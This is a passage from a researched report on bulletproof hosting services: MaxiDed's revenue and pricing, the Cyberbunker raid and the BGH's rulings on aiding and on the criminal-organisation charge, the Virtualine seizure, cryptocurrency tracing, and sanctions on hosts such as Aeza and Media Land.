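Noroozian and colleagues think competition kept prices down on the MaxiDed platform, because too many merchants were selling much the same thing. Trend Micro's *Bulletproof Hosting Services*, which summarises research from 2015, also gives a modest price of around $70 a month for a dedicated server. Studies before Noroozian's had suggested that bulletproof hosts charge far more than ordinary ones, but the evidence was anecdotal.

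### Who pays when a server goes down

MaxiDed could also keep prices low because its customers bore most of the cost of a takedown. They settled their invoices from money they had already paid into a MaxiDed account, so the merchant had the full rent before ordering the server. If the upstream provider shut the server down early, the customer got no refund.

Customers limited their losses by renting for short periods. If a customer paid three months in advance for a spoofing server at $174 a month and the upstream provider closed it on day 25, the customer would lose 68 days, worth about $380. A customer who had paid for one month would lose six days, worth about $34. Customers with the riskiest plans rented by the month, while those who bought ordinary packages typically paid for three months.

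In the spoofing group, 19 per cent of leases ended early, and the median affected customer lost 6 days of a 31-day lease. Multiplying 0.19 by 6/31 gives a loss of about 4 per cent of the rent, or less than $7 a month on a $174 server. This estimate is rough because it uses a median where an average would be better, and it leaves out abuse fees and the trouble of setting up a new server. But even if the loss were three times as high, it would be about $20 a month, much less than the extra customers were already paying for permission to spoof.

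It is less clear how much protection the extra money bought. Upstream providers also closed 16 per cent of the servers that allowed no abuse, because customers were abusing those too. MaxiDed's administrators disliked this abuse, since those customers should have bought the more expensive package. That figure includes lawful customers, who presumably lowered the average, so someone who abused an ordinary server probably faced a risk of closure higher than 16 per cent. For most customers, though, a "bulletproof" server was disposable, and they had to keep their own operations running when it disappeared. Noroozian and colleagues suggest calling such hosts "agile abuse enablers" instead.

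### Where the money went

Customers paid MaxiDed $3.4 million in all. It passed $1.59 million to the merchants and paid upstream providers $1.53 million for the servers it sold itself. Ordinary servers accounted for 99 per cent of those upstream payments. That left $280,618, or about 8 per cent of revenue, from which MaxiDed still had to pay for staff, offices and equipment, which the database doesn't record.

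Two merchants received most of the $1.59 million, and three of the fourteen received nothing. The merchants' profits are unknown because the database doesn't show what they paid for servers, but much of their income must also have gone to upstream providers. Legitimate hosting companies therefore probably took in more of the customers' money than MaxiDed and its merchants kept, whether or not those companies knew what their servers were for.

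MaxiDed's owners made far more from a side business, DepFile, a file-sharing service that sold monthly subscriptions and became a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile took in $12.9 million between 2013 and 2018 and made a profit of $4.4 million, more than fifteen times MaxiDed's profit. It rented its servers through a MaxiDed customer account but never paid the bills, which came to $399,123. If it had paid, MaxiDed's profit would have been about $680,000. Noroozian and colleagues speculate that the owners valued MaxiDed mainly as a source of cheap servers for DepFile.

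With such thin margins, a small rise in costs might seem enough to close a host like this. A 9 per cent rise in MaxiDed's recorded costs of $3.11 million would have wiped out seven years of profit if revenue had stayed the same. If DepFile had paid its bills, costs would have had to rise by 22 per cent to do the same.

MaxiDed's history suggests that it could survive losses. It earned about $630,000 from 2011 to 2013, but its profit then shrank every year, to $7,000 in 2016. It lost $306,000 in 2017 and another $185,000 in the first months of 2018. It was still open when the police arrived, presumably because its sideline, DepFile, was making about a million dollars a year. A host without that income might have closed sooner or raised its prices.

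MaxiDed's profit was more directly exposed to the cost of handling payments, paying staff and staying hidden than to its merchants' costs. About half of its recorded costs were the merchants' 80 per cent share of sales. If upstream providers had raised the merchants' costs, the merchants would have had to absorb the increase or charge customers more, and MaxiDed would still have collected its 20 per cent on whatever they sold.

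### Where could someone have cut MaxiDed off?

Two of MaxiDed's merchants offered 89 per cent of the packages that allowed abuse and made 70 per cent of the sales. (The paper's closing discussion gives 94 per cent, apparently by mistake, since elsewhere that is the combined share of five sellers.) Stopping these two would have hurt MaxiDed badly, but outsiders had no way of knowing who they were or even that MaxiDed used merchants. Closing MaxiDed probably did the two merchants little harm. They may have lost some money that it owed them, but they could sell through another marketplace.

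MaxiDed's servers came from 394 upstream hosting companies. Fifteen of these hosted half of the abuse-permitting servers sold, and 57 hosted 80 per cent. If the fifteen had all refused such customers, the merchants could have tried hundreds of others. The fifteen don't seem to have offered anything special, since only five of them supplied both of the largest merchants. The merchant who specialised in riskier packages moved between providers for years and never ran short of servers for scanning or spoofing.

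An upstream provider would also have had trouble recognising the merchants. Most of them seem to have bought servers like any other retail customer, which would leave no delegated block in Whois for the method of Alrwais and colleagues to examine. Noroozian and colleagues looked up ten of MaxiDed's servers at each of 22 reputable providers, chosen because they were likely to keep good records. Only 24 per cent of the records showed that the provider had delegated the address to anyone, so the method would have missed the other 76 per cent. None of the records named MaxiDed. The share of delegated addresses was probably lower still among less careful providers.

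Payments were a better target for enforcement, at least in the early years. MaxiDed accepted 23 payment methods over time, but WebMoney brought in 44 per cent of its revenue and bitcoin 39 per cent. PayPal became much harder for MaxiDed to use during 2015, and the company dropped it completely in early 2018. By then it had added eight more cryptocurrencies.

Other criminal services once depended even more on a single payment company. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) examined leaked records from services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. One of them, Asylum, took 99.4 per cent of its revenue through PayPal. Noroozian and colleagues cite later research by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, which found that a similar service became less profitable after losing its regulated payment channel but still made money with cryptocurrency.

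MaxiDed had diversified its outgoing payments much less. It paid merchants only through WebMoney and Epayments, and its own upstream providers through WebMoney and PayPal. WebMoney might therefore have been able to disrupt the business, even quite late on, by closing MaxiDed's accounts. The merchants could perhaps have accepted bitcoin, but they would still have needed to pay hosting companies, not all of which would have taken it.

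Cryptocurrency payments often go through a company as well. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes research by Richard Sanders, an investigator who signed up for 122 services used by cybercriminals, including bulletproof hosts. All 122 used Cryptomus, a payment processor based in Vancouver. Sanders chose which services to investigate, so the figure isn't a market share. Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Firm Cryptomus Fined Record $126 Million by Canada Agency* (2025) reports that Canada's anti-money-laundering agency fined the company behind Cryptomus C$177 million ($126 million) in October 2025, the agency's largest penalty on record. The agency alleged that the company had broken the rules on suspicious transactions thousands of times in one month.

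A host can avoid payment processors by having customers pay into its own unhosted wallet, as Virtualine did, but it may still need a company to turn the cryptocurrency into ordinary money. The United States sanctioned the bulletproof host Aeza Group in July 2025 and listed one of its cryptocurrency addresses. According to TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Aeza Group*, that address had received more than $350,000 and regularly sent money to exchanges and payment companies. The amount is a poor guide to Aeza's total income because a host can use any number of addresses. The transfers suggest that regulated companies still had a chance to intervene.

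Blacklists caught few of MaxiDed's customers. In 2017 the customers used 906 internet addresses and 3,573 registered domain names. Spamhaus's domain blacklist did best, with 696 of the names, or 19 per cent. PhishTank, a list of phishing sites, included 18. Noroozian and colleagues call the results disappointing and think they confirm that blacklisting does little to disrupt abuse.

That may slightly understate how well the blacklists work, since they cover spam, phishing, malware and botnets. Nearly half of the abuse-permitting servers that customers rented were in the two mildest groups, typically used for pirated films, adult content or VPNs, which a phishing list wouldn't include. But upstream providers didn't shut down many servers either. In every group, at least three-quarters of the leases ran their full term.

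The remaining target was the marketplace, MaxiDed itself. Police closed it, but only after a wiretap of more than two years and with the cooperation of two countries. Noroozian and colleagues doubt that police can do this often. They think a credible threat of prosecution could still help, because MaxiDed advertised openly on the public web. If operators had to hide, they would have higher costs and probably fewer customers. But some buyers would pay more for a better-hidden host, so prices might rise too.

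### Prices and customers since 2018

MaxiDed's records can't show what a host with its own network earns. Such a host pays for equipment and connections, while MaxiDed paid for other companies' servers. It may also be able to charge more because it can ignore complaints for longer. MaxiDed was also unusual because it supplied servers to a much more profitable business that its owners had.

At least one other set of internal records exists. *Hackers leak data from major bulletproof hosting provider* (Cimpanu, 2025) reported that an unnamed hacker had published files from Media Land, the St Petersburg host. The files cover past customers, the services they bought and what they hosted. They could support a similar study of a larger and more recent host, but researchers have no police wiretap to compare them with and would have to check them another way.

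Recent prices are scarce and hard to compare. After Alexander Volosovik, the head of Media Land, disappeared from the forums in April 2026, an alleged former reseller of his launched a competing fast-flux service at $80 for one domain name, according to Intel 471. The seller promised better uptime for the same price as earlier services. This price can't be compared with MaxiDed's, which was per server, but the sales pitch suggests that sellers still compete on price. Intel 471 says the market has become more fragmented as the authorities put pressure on established hosts, with former resellers and new brands taking over their customers.

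Some serious criminals also rent most of their servers from ordinary hosting companies. In February 2025 someone leaked about 196,000 chat messages from Black Basta, a ransomware group. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* (2025) found that the group kept its most important servers at ordinary hosts such as Hetzner in Germany. It rented them through resellers that accepted cryptocurrency, and the hosting companies didn't know who the real customer was. The group used bulletproof hosts only a little, for tasks such as fast flux and control servers that were likely to attract complaints.

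Another reading of the leaks gives bulletproof hosting a much larger role. HEAL Security's *Inside the Leaks that Exposed the Hidden Infrastructure Behind a Ransomware Operation*, which republishes press coverage of an analysis by the security company Analyst1, says Black Basta had about 200 servers at Media Land. Both accounts could be right if the group used Media Land for bulk capacity and kept its sensitive systems elsewhere. But Flare's account deserves more weight because Flare worked directly from the messages and identified particular servers, while the figure of 200 is second-hand.

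A successful ransomware group can easily afford the rent. At MaxiDed's median price, 200 dedicated servers would cost about $29,000 a month. Flare cites an estimate that Black Basta had collected more than $100 million in ransoms by November 2023, about a year and a half after it appeared. Doubling the price of its servers would hardly have affected it. A spammer or the owner of a small piracy site would be more likely to notice, so measures that raise the cost of bulletproof hosting would probably drive away the less dangerous customers first.

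Customers who can pass as ordinary ones may pay very little. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* (2025) analyses the leaked accounts of APT35, a hacking group linked to the Iranian state, which rented servers from ordinary hosts and resellers under false European identities. The group's ledger lists 55 bitcoin payments between October 2023 and December 2024, averaging about $56, and many of its payments through Cryptomus were between €12 and €18. DomainTools thinks the group kept its payments small to avoid financial checks, but small virtual servers are cheap anyway.

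## What do police gain by seizing a host's servers?

Seizing a host's servers takes its customers offline and can give prosecutors enough evidence to convict the people who ran it. It is less useful for finding the customers, because a host that never asked for names has none on file. For example, police raided Cyberbunker, a data centre in a former military bunker in western Germany, in September 2019. A court later convicted all eight defendants of belonging to a criminal organisation, but acquitted them of aiding more than 240,000 crimes that other people committed using the servers. By 2021 prosecutors had opened 227 follow-up cases, but dropped most because they couldn't identify the customers.

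### From one bunker to another

From about 2000, Cyberbunker's founder ran a data centre in a former NATO bunker he had bought in the Netherlands. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2023), a fire there led to the discovery of an ecstasy laboratory. Dutch investigators began to take an interest in him, and he decided to move the business to Germany.

In June 2013 a Dutch foundation chaired by the founder bought a 13-hectare military site in Traben-Trarbach, a town on the Moselle, from the German state. Its bunker had five underground floors and more than 300 rooms. The founder's partner and two of his sons worked with him, and five of the eight eventual defendants lived on the site rent-free. One of them had first come as an intern. The group gradually moved its servers over from the Netherlands, while its website continued to suggest that they were there. The group registered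 most of its internet addresses to a Dutch letterbox company, so police who looked one up found the wrong firm.

Cyberbunker's customers could order a server from any email address, without giving a name or signing a contract. The company offered discounts for anonymous payment, and customers paid more than 90 per cent of the rent in bitcoin. It promised to host anything except child sexual abuse material and terrorism, under a "stay online policy, no matter what!" Staff could have looked at the servers' contents, but the court found no evidence that they ever did.

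### What customers did with the servers

Cyberbunker's largest documented customer was Wall Street Market, a marketplace on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. By the end of 2017 it was the second-largest dark-web market in the world. Between October 2016 and May 2019 its sellers made 239,617 drug sales worth about €41 million, including 160 kilograms of cocaine and 2.64 tonnes of marijuana. In 2019 the market's operators were earning €100,000 to €150,000 a month in commission and paying Cyberbunker €3,735 a month in rent, less than 4 per cent of that income.

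Other customers ran the earlier drug market Cannabis Road and another dark web market, Flugsvamp 2.0. The court also found phishing sites, illegal copies of copyrighted works and, despite the host's own rule against them, sites that distributed sexual images of children.

Cyberbunker set up email addresses for abuse complaints to look like a respectable host. Staff left about 80 per cent of the messages unread and ignored most of the rest. When they replied, they used false names and the letterbox company's email address, and claimed that the abuse would stop. They then formally asked the customer to end the abuse, but promised to keep the server online whatever was on it. They also offered a new internet address or a paid "stealth service" to hide the current one. The group shut servers down in only a few cases, after repeated complaints, because it worried that its upstream provider would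 block its addresses or disconnect the whole bunker.

Staff answered police requests late or not at all. When one request revealed that a customer was running a drug market, the founder destroyed the server's hard disk. In November 2018 an employee falsely told the authorities that another set of data had already been deleted because the customer hadn't paid. Sending a host like this a written request for data is worse than sending none, because the host learns which disk to destroy. A surprise raid gives investigators a chance to seize the data before the host can destroy it.

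### The raid and the trial

Police raided the bunker on 26 September 2019. Some defendants claimed not to have known about any crimes, but the Trier Regional Court rejected this. Forensic analysis of the seized servers and other storage devices was important to that finding, but the court also relied heavily on a full confession by the data centre's manager and on Cyberbunker's own website, which publicly advertised the host's policy.

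On 13 December 2021 the court sentenced the founder to five years and nine months in prison. Six other defendants received sentences ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months, and the former intern received a one-year suspended sentence. The manager, who was second in command, got only two and a half years, presumably because he had confessed. Both sides appealed, and on 12 September 2023 the BGH upheld all the convictions and acquittals.

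The BGH did correct the Trier court's finding that 83.86 per cent of customers used their servers for crime. That figure was the share of servers with criminal content among those found in the raid that the court could show were rented. The BGH pointed out that this didn't measure the share of customers, since some rented several servers and others shared one. The calculation also covered a single day, while the charges covered more than six years. The judges still accepted that customers had used most of the rented space for crime throughout that period, but they found no sound basis for an exact figure.

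The raid also recovered money and equipment, although less than prosecutors wanted at first. The founder had exchanged bitcoin rent for €1,034,910.50, which was paid between January 2014 and July 2018 into a bank account only he controlled. The Trier court ordered him to forfeit €867,875.95 of it, after deducting a share for lawful customers. The BGH said the court should not have deducted anything, because running the data centre was itself the crime, but it couldn't raise the amount because prosecutors had not appealed that point.

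For the same reason, the BGH overturned the Trier court's refusal to confiscate a long list of computers and other equipment. The lower court had refused because nobody could link each item to a particular customer's crime. The BGH held that no such link was needed, because all the data centre's equipment had served the criminal organisation. It sent the confiscation question back to a different chamber in Trier.

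### Why the court convicted them of one crime and not the other

The aiding charges in the judgment add up to 244,762 offences, though reports of the trial usually put the number at about 249,000. Nearly all were drug sales on Wall Street Market, the only customer for which prosecutors charged all eight defendants with aiding. The acquittals depended on what the defendants knew and when they learned it.

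| Customer's service | Crimes the court found | When any defendant learned what it was |
|---|---|---|
| Cannabis Road | 3,955 drug sales, the last by 24 August 2014 | 26 August 2014, from emails with the customer |
| Wall Street Market | 239,617 drug sales, the last by 2 May 2019 | After police seized a server on 2 May 2019 |
| Forum trading in drugs, counterfeit money and forged identity papers | 214 offences while Cyberbunker hosted it | Never, as far as the court could establish |
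| Two shops for synthetic drugs | 46 sales, the last on 23 October 2017 | Possibly not until 30 October 2017, from a police request |
| Botnet control server | Charged as one attempted computer sabotage | 13 December 2016, from an abuse complaint |

To convict someone of aiding a crime in Germany, prosecutors must prove "double intent". The helper must mean to assist the offender and must also grasp the essential features of the offence, including what kind of wrong it is. *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet* (Safferling, 2023) treats this requirement as central to the Cyberbunker case. The helper doesn't need to be certain or to know details such as dates or buyers. It is normally enough to think that a particular kind of crime is likely and to accept it. But Cyberbunker's staff had thought only that customers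 were probably committing some crime on the internet, which the BGH held was too vague.

What a host learns later doesn't make its earlier help criminal. Suppose a host rents a server to a cannabis shop in January, knowing only that many of its customers are criminals. In March the police send the host a request describing the shop, and in April the host gives the shop a new address so it can keep trading. Under the BGH's reasoning, the host can be guilty of aiding the sales that follow, but not those from January and February.

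After the founder learned about the Cannabis Road market, he kept it online until Dutch investigators intervened in October 2014, but the last sale in the charges took place two days before he learned of it. When he found out about the botnet, he switched off its servers immediately.

The judgment describes defendants knowingly protecting other drug markets, as when the founder and his eldest son destroyed a market's hard disk. The aiding charges did not include those incidents and concerned crimes that prosecutors could count and date. The incidents may have been left out partly because destroying a market's disk would also destroy its sales records.

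### How ignorance failed as a defence

Membership of a criminal organisation is a separate offence under section 129 of the German Criminal Code. The organisation must be an organised group of more than two people, set up to last, with a common interest beyond each member's own profit. It must aim to commit crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least two years, though this need not be its main goal. Prosecutors don't have to show that any particular member committed one of those crimes.

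The BGH first decided that Cyberbunker's ordinary operations were not criminal in themselves, because renting out servers without knowing what they were for didn't amount to aiding a crime. But the group had promised to keep customers online after learning about specific crimes, and it often did so. Hosting with that knowledge was aiding, so the group's business plan included committing crimes. All eight defendants knew the plan and worked to carry it out, which was enough to convict them.

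The defence argued that renting out servers is a neutral, everyday service. German courts protect people who provide such services, unless the provider knows that the customer's only aim is to commit a crime, or sees such a high risk of one that they are effectively siding with the criminal. The BGH said Cyberbunker's service was never neutral, because it included concealment and protection from the authorities.

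The judges acknowledged that some scholars would accept a less specific intent in such cases, but they declined to lower the standard for internet crime and left that to parliament. The existing standard may reward hosts for not opening their mail, but there is good reason to be cautious about lowering it. Any large host knows that some of its customers are criminals, so if general awareness were enough, ordinary hosts could be guilty of aiding crimes they knew nothing about.

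The criminal-organisation charge won't apply to every bulletproof host, though. Section 129 requires at least three people with a common interest beyond profit. The BGH relied partly on the group's ideological commitment to an internet free from state control. It also considered the group's secrecy, its heavy investment and the shared living arrangements of several members in the compound. Prosecutors might find it harder to prove a common interest among independent merchants who sell through a marketplace like MaxiDed.

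Prosecutors don't need to show that the host was an organisation if they can prove knowledge of a specific crime, as they did in the Dutch Mirai case.

### The EU exemption for hosts

The BGH applied the exemption for unknowing hosts in the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000. The Digital Services Act has since replaced that exemption with a very similar rule. The exemption makes it even harder to convict an ordinary host of aiding a crime, because prosecutors must prove that the person charged actually knew about the content or activity, not merely suspected it and carried on.

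The BGH gave two reasons why Cyberbunker could not use the exemption. First, the exemption covers only neutral, technical and passive storage, whereas Cyberbunker sold storage together with protection from the police, and claiming the exemption for such a service would be an abuse of EU law. Second, the exemption requires that the host not know about the crimes, but the crimes that made the group a criminal organisation were ones it kept supporting after it learned of them.

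Losing the hosting exemption doesn't make a host guilty of aiding. The Trier court had thought that the exemption would protect the Cyberbunker defendants. The BGH disagreed, but it upheld the acquittals because prosecutors hadn't proved the double intent required to convict anyone of aiding.

Under a similar exception in the recitals of the Digital Services Act, a provider loses the exemption if it deliberately collaborates with customers in illegal activity, for example by making clear that its service is meant for that purpose. This would probably apply to a host that advertises on crime forums.

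### What section 127 changed

On 1 October 2021 Germany made it a crime to operate an internet trading platform whose purpose is to enable or promote certain offences. The basic maximum sentence under section 127 of the Criminal Code is five years. The offence didn't exist when police raided Cyberbunker, and criminal law can't apply retroactively, so it played no part in the convictions.

The government's draft in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* would also have covered people who supply servers for such platforms. The enacted offence, Section 127, covers only operating a platform, so prosecutors still have to charge a host that merely rents out the server with aiding. Section 127 should make this easier when the host knows a customer is running a drug market, because prosecutors could charge the host with aiding the market's operation and wouldn't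 need to connect it to individual sales.

However, Section 127 would probably not have filled the gap in the Cyberbunker case. The defendants learned which servers held markets too late for that knowledge to support the charges, and a host can hardly intend to help run a market it doesn't know about. The government had wanted to reach platform operators who don't know which goods or services their users trade, which is different from not knowing that a server holds a market.

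Legal scholars disagreed about whether Germany needed the law. Zöller (2021), in *Die Strafbarkeit des Betreibens krimineller Handelsplattformen im Internet*, argues that existing law left no gap and that the new section is badly drafted. The Cyberbunker convictions partly support him, since the older law on criminal organisations was enough to imprison seven people, though it would not have worked against someone who ran a market alone. In an expert statement on the draft, Eisele approved of excluding platforms that users exploit for crime only in individual cases, which protects ordinary online marketplaces.

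### What seized servers reveal about customers

A seizure can give police a host's account records, its logs of who connected and when, and whatever customers left on the disks. At Cyberbunker the account records were nearly useless because they might contain only an email address and some bitcoin payments. The disks were much more informative. Details of the crimes committed through the three largest platforms filled nine ring binders attached to the Trier judgment.

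Even so, the judgment describes Cannabis Road's operators and sellers as unidentified. Investigators could use the data to total the sales and the weight of cannabis sold without knowing who the sellers were. This fits the follow-up cases, most of which prosecutors dropped for lack of a suspect. The figure of 227 dates from 2021, only two years after the raid, so it excludes any later successes. It also does not count the support that a server's contents can give to cases already open elsewhere.

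Other hosts have deliberately kept even less. In August 2023 the authorities seized LolekHosted, which advertised complete privacy and kept no logs. According to TechRadar's *"Bulletproof" Lolek hosting site seized*, American prosecutors accused its Polish founder of letting customers register with false information and of keeping no records of the internet addresses connecting to its servers. They said attackers had used the host in about 50 attacks by the ransomware group NetWalker. The authorities reported arresting five people accused, as in the Cyberbunker case, of running the host, though the founder was still a fugitive.

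MaxiDed's seized database was far more complete, because the operators of a marketplace have to track how much they owe each merchant. But even detailed account records did not necessarily identify MaxiDed's customers, who could choose their own names.

### Virtualine

The seizure of Virtualine in October 2026 is a more recent test. The host also traded as Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech. Help Net Security reports that Silent Push had been watching the host since 11 February 2026, when servers moved from Railnet, a known bulletproof host, to a newly registered network called Omegatech.

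The US Justice Department announced the seizure of Virtualine's main domain on 28 October. When Dutch police took machines from the Limburg data centre, the hundreds of virtual servers running on them went offline. Meanwhile, American and German police seized cryptocurrency and took action against the suspects, according to Cybernews.

Dutch police said that all of the more than 3,000 customers in the seized data had used the servers for crime. They made this strong claim within days of the seizure, and the BGH's criticism of the Trier statistic is another reason to treat it carefully. The data also included far more customers than the number of virtual servers that went offline. Many of them may have been former customers or rented machines elsewhere.

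Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale politieactie tegen bulletproof hoster* reports that police said they were already following up on the customers but gave no results. TechRadar noted at the time that nobody had announced any arrests. A November summary, Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026), mentions no arrests or charges either. The data may still be useful, since follow-up cases can take years. But because Virtualine promised anonymity, police may face the same problem they did at Cyberbunker.

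Within hours of the seizure, Virtualine published an open letter on a new domain and assured its followers on Telegram that their data was safe. That contradicts the police, who have a motive to worry Virtualine's customers, just as Virtualine has a motive to reassure them. Virtualine wrote in the letter that it could rebrand and build a new website in a day or less. According to Silent Push, parts of the Omegatech network were still reachable but had lost most of their connections to the rest of the internet.

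Virtualine's operators may face greater legal risk than Cyberbunker's did. Besides the police warnings about the child abuse forum, the company allegedly received others from an American child protection centre and a victim's lawyer. If prosecutors can prove that it kept helping the forum after these warnings, they will have shown specific knowledge followed by further help, which was missing from the charges against Cyberbunker.

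Virtualine's plan for moving customers after a police request is also a problem for the defence. Cyberbunker's "no matter what" policy helped convict its staff because it committed them to supporting customers even after learning of those customers' crimes. Virtualine advertised the same commitment as a paid extra. Virtualine's operators deny the accusations about child abuse material and say the other claims about its customers deserve a fair investigation.

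### Following the payments

Payment records may help identify a customer who registered under a false name. Bitcoin transactions appear on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. Each entry shows the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time. The addresses are strings of characters with no names attached, so investigators have to work out who controls them.

Police usually start with a bitcoin address they know belongs to the host, perhaps from a test purchase or seized records. Suppose that address receives 0.003 bitcoin from address A, which two days earlier received 0.01 bitcoin from a large exchange, a company where people buy cryptocurrency with ordinary money. The ledger doesn't contain the customer's name, but the exchange should have checked their identity, and police can ask for the record.

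Investigators can also group addresses. If one payment draws money from both A and another address, C, the same person probably controls both, because spending from an address requires its private key. The investigators can then search C's history too. This inference can be wrong, because several people can build a transaction jointly. Even a correct trace leads only to the person who opened the exchange account, who may have sold or lent it to someone else.

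Police can also trace money in the other direction, from the host to wherever it cashes out. Cyberbunker's money was easy to connect to a person because more than a million euros had arrived in a bank account its founder controlled. Hosts are generally easier to trace than their customers because they receive many payments and eventually need money for electricity, equipment and wages.

Payments from unhosted wallets are still visible, but a Transparency International U.S. (2026) report on digital assets notes that a transaction can be visible on a blockchain and still involve someone unidentified. Investigators may still get a name if the money came from an exchange one step earlier, but if it has only moved between unhosted wallets, they may see the whole route without having anyone to ask for a name.

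Virtualine's "NO-AML" addresses kept its income away from exchanges and payment processors, which check incoming money against lists of suspicious addresses and can freeze it. But the payments were still on the public ledger, so once investigators knew the addresses, they could look up every payment those addresses had received.

Other tools make the trail harder to follow. A mixer pools cryptocurrency from many people and pays each of them back with somebody else's coins, so the ledger no longer shows which deposit funded which withdrawal. Analysts can sometimes match deposits to withdrawals by amount and timing, but the match is at best probable. Privacy coins such as Monero hide the sender, the recipient and the amount on the ledger, which leaves much less to analyse.

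Criminals can also move money between blockchains, which is known as chain-hopping. Europol says ransomware groups now do this within minutes, using mixers and exchanges that have no central operator. According to TRM Labs' *International Operation Dismantles EUR 336 Million Ransomware Laundering Pipeline AudiA6*, ransomware money passing through mixers fell to $48 million in 2024, after police shut down several of them. Money passing through bridges, which connect blockchains, reached $100 million in 2025. TRM says investigators can still trace this money, but most bridge users are doing nothing wrong, so police can't simply shut the bridges down.

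### What tracing found about Virtualine's income

TRM Labs and Chainalysis both analysed payments to Virtualine, and both sell tracing tools and services. Fortune (2026) reports that IRS criminal investigators use both companies, and one of the agency's former lead agents now runs investigations at TRM. Chainalysis also supported the Virtualine investigation. The companies therefore have expertise and good access, but also a commercial interest in showing that tracing works.

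TRM found that Virtualine had received more money from illicit sources in 2026 than any other bulletproof host it tracked, close to a fifth of the total. This figure isn't a market share, because the total includes only payments that TRM could attribute to crime and that went to addresses it knew belonged to the hosts. A host that changed its addresses often or took mainly privacy coins would look smaller than it was.

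Press accounts of TRM's analysis break down the money by source. The drug market figure is from TecnoAndroid's *Virtualine, l’FBI sequestra il dominio del bulletproof hosting*, and the rest are from CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026).

| Source of payments | Share |
|---|---|
| Drug market that TRM links to Russia | about 44% |
| Sextortion (blackmail over sexual images) | 16.6% |
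| Mixers | 12.8% |
| Ransomware groups | 4.8% |
| Other services used by cybercriminals | 3.2% |
| Malware infrastructure | 2% |

The press accounts describe these as shares of Virtualine's income or of its financial flows. If TRM calculated them only from the payments it could attribute, the customers' shares of Virtualine's total income would be lower. The ransomware groups, which included Qilin, DragonForce and INC, paid Virtualine much less than the drug market did, although ransomware features prominently in most accounts of the case. A customer that paid little rent may still have done serious harm, since one cheap server can be enough for a very expensive attack.

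The table also makes the sources of the payments look more certain than the ledger can establish. A payment from a drug market's wallet might have come from the market's operators, paying for their own servers, or from a seller, since sellers often keep their earnings in the market's wallet and could have paid Virtualine directly from there. TRM seems to assume it was the operators when it calls the market Virtualine's largest customer. The mixer payments are even harder to interpret, because they might have come from a mixer renting servers or from any customer who had used a mixer first.

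Chainalysis found direct links between Virtualine's payment addresses and ransomware operators, Russian-language crime forums, illicit shops, phishing and scams. It also found links to the servers behind infostealers, programs that steal passwords and other data from infected computers. TRM noticed regular payments in 2026 from one infostealer, StealC, which suggested a continuing business relationship. The two companies agree on the kinds of criminals involved, which makes the general picture more credible. But both used the same public ledger, and each used its own labels for who controls which address, so outsiders can't easily check either result.

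These findings also concern groups and services, but police need to identify individuals. The seized customer data could help if it shows which account made which payment. Investigators could then start from a particular server, find the payment for it and trace that payment back, in the hope of reaching an exchange that has the customer's name on record.

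## Do sanctions and network disconnection stop hosts that raids cannot reach?

Sanctions and disconnection often force a host in an uncooperative country to change its name, suppliers and network number, but they seldom keep it offline for long. The best-documented example is Stark Industries, which the European Union sanctioned in May 2025. Its owners had already begun moving the network to other companies, and customers could keep using it. A year later, Dutch investigators used those sanctions to arrest two men accused of supplying the renamed business, and they seized more than 800 servers.

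### What a sanctions listing forbids

A government sanctions a host by listing it and forbidding people and companies under its jurisdiction to deal with it. The U.S. Treasury set out the American rules in *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, which announced the listing of Aeza Group, a host in St Petersburg, on 1 July 2025. As with Funnull, Americans must freeze a listed host's property and report it to the Treasury, and they may not supply the host or buy from it. The ban also covers transactions within or passing through the United States, which can include a dollar payment between two foreign companies. Someone who breaks the rules unknowingly can still receive a civil penalty, and a foreign bank that deals with a listed host may risk sanctions itself.

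Suppose only the United States sanctions a Russian host. The host leases addresses from an American broker, buys its connection from a German carrier and a Russian one, and takes bitcoin from a customer in Brazil. The broker must stop leasing to the host at once. The German carrier can continue without breaking European law, though it may worry about its American bank. The Russian carrier can also continue. The Brazilian can still pay from an unhosted wallet, but an American exchange is barred from handling the payment. The sanctions hurt this host only as much as it depends on American companies and on foreign ones that fear the Treasury.

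The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land in November 2025, and the law firm Baker McKenzie compares their rules. The American rules are described above. Britain prohibits anyone from dealing with a listed company's funds or economic resources, or making any available to it, directly or indirectly. In Australia, providing assets to a listed company is punishable by up to ten years in prison. The EU also forbids making economic resources available to listed persons, and Dutch investigators evidently think these resources can include servers and internet connections.

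The American ban automatically covers any company in which listed persons together own at least half. Aeza's three owners held 33 per cent each, and the Treasury listed them all. If two of them founded a new host and took 30 per cent each, the ban would cover it from its first day. But if a friend held the shares for them, a supplier who checked the ownership records would find no listed name and would probably keep dealing with the company until the Treasury named it.

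### Three Russian hosts

The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned ZServers, a Russian host, in February 2025. According to CyberScoop, officials accused it of leasing servers and large numbers of internet addresses to criminals, including the ransomware group LockBit. The UK government also sanctioned XHOST Internet Solutions LP and six employees. Soon afterwards, Dutch police took down 127 servers linked to ZServers and XHOST, according to 10alert, an anonymous site that republishes security news. If that account is right, the sanctions alone had not taken those servers offline, and the most immediate damage came from a raid in a cooperating country.

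Aeza had served several ransomware and password-stealing groups, according to the Treasury, and its British branch leased IP addresses to criminals. Aeza reacted to its sanctions listing within weeks. Silent Push found that a company called Hypercore obtained a new AS number on 10 July 2025, nine days after the listing. By 20 July, Aeza's address ranges had begun moving to that number.

American and British officials sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November as an alleged front for Aeza. Hypercore is registered in Britain, so Aeza had allegedly chosen a country whose police were already working with the Treasury on the case. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* reports that the new sanctions also named companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, Aeza's new director and another employee. Officials said Aeza had rebranded and built new infrastructure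 to hide its connection with the old business.

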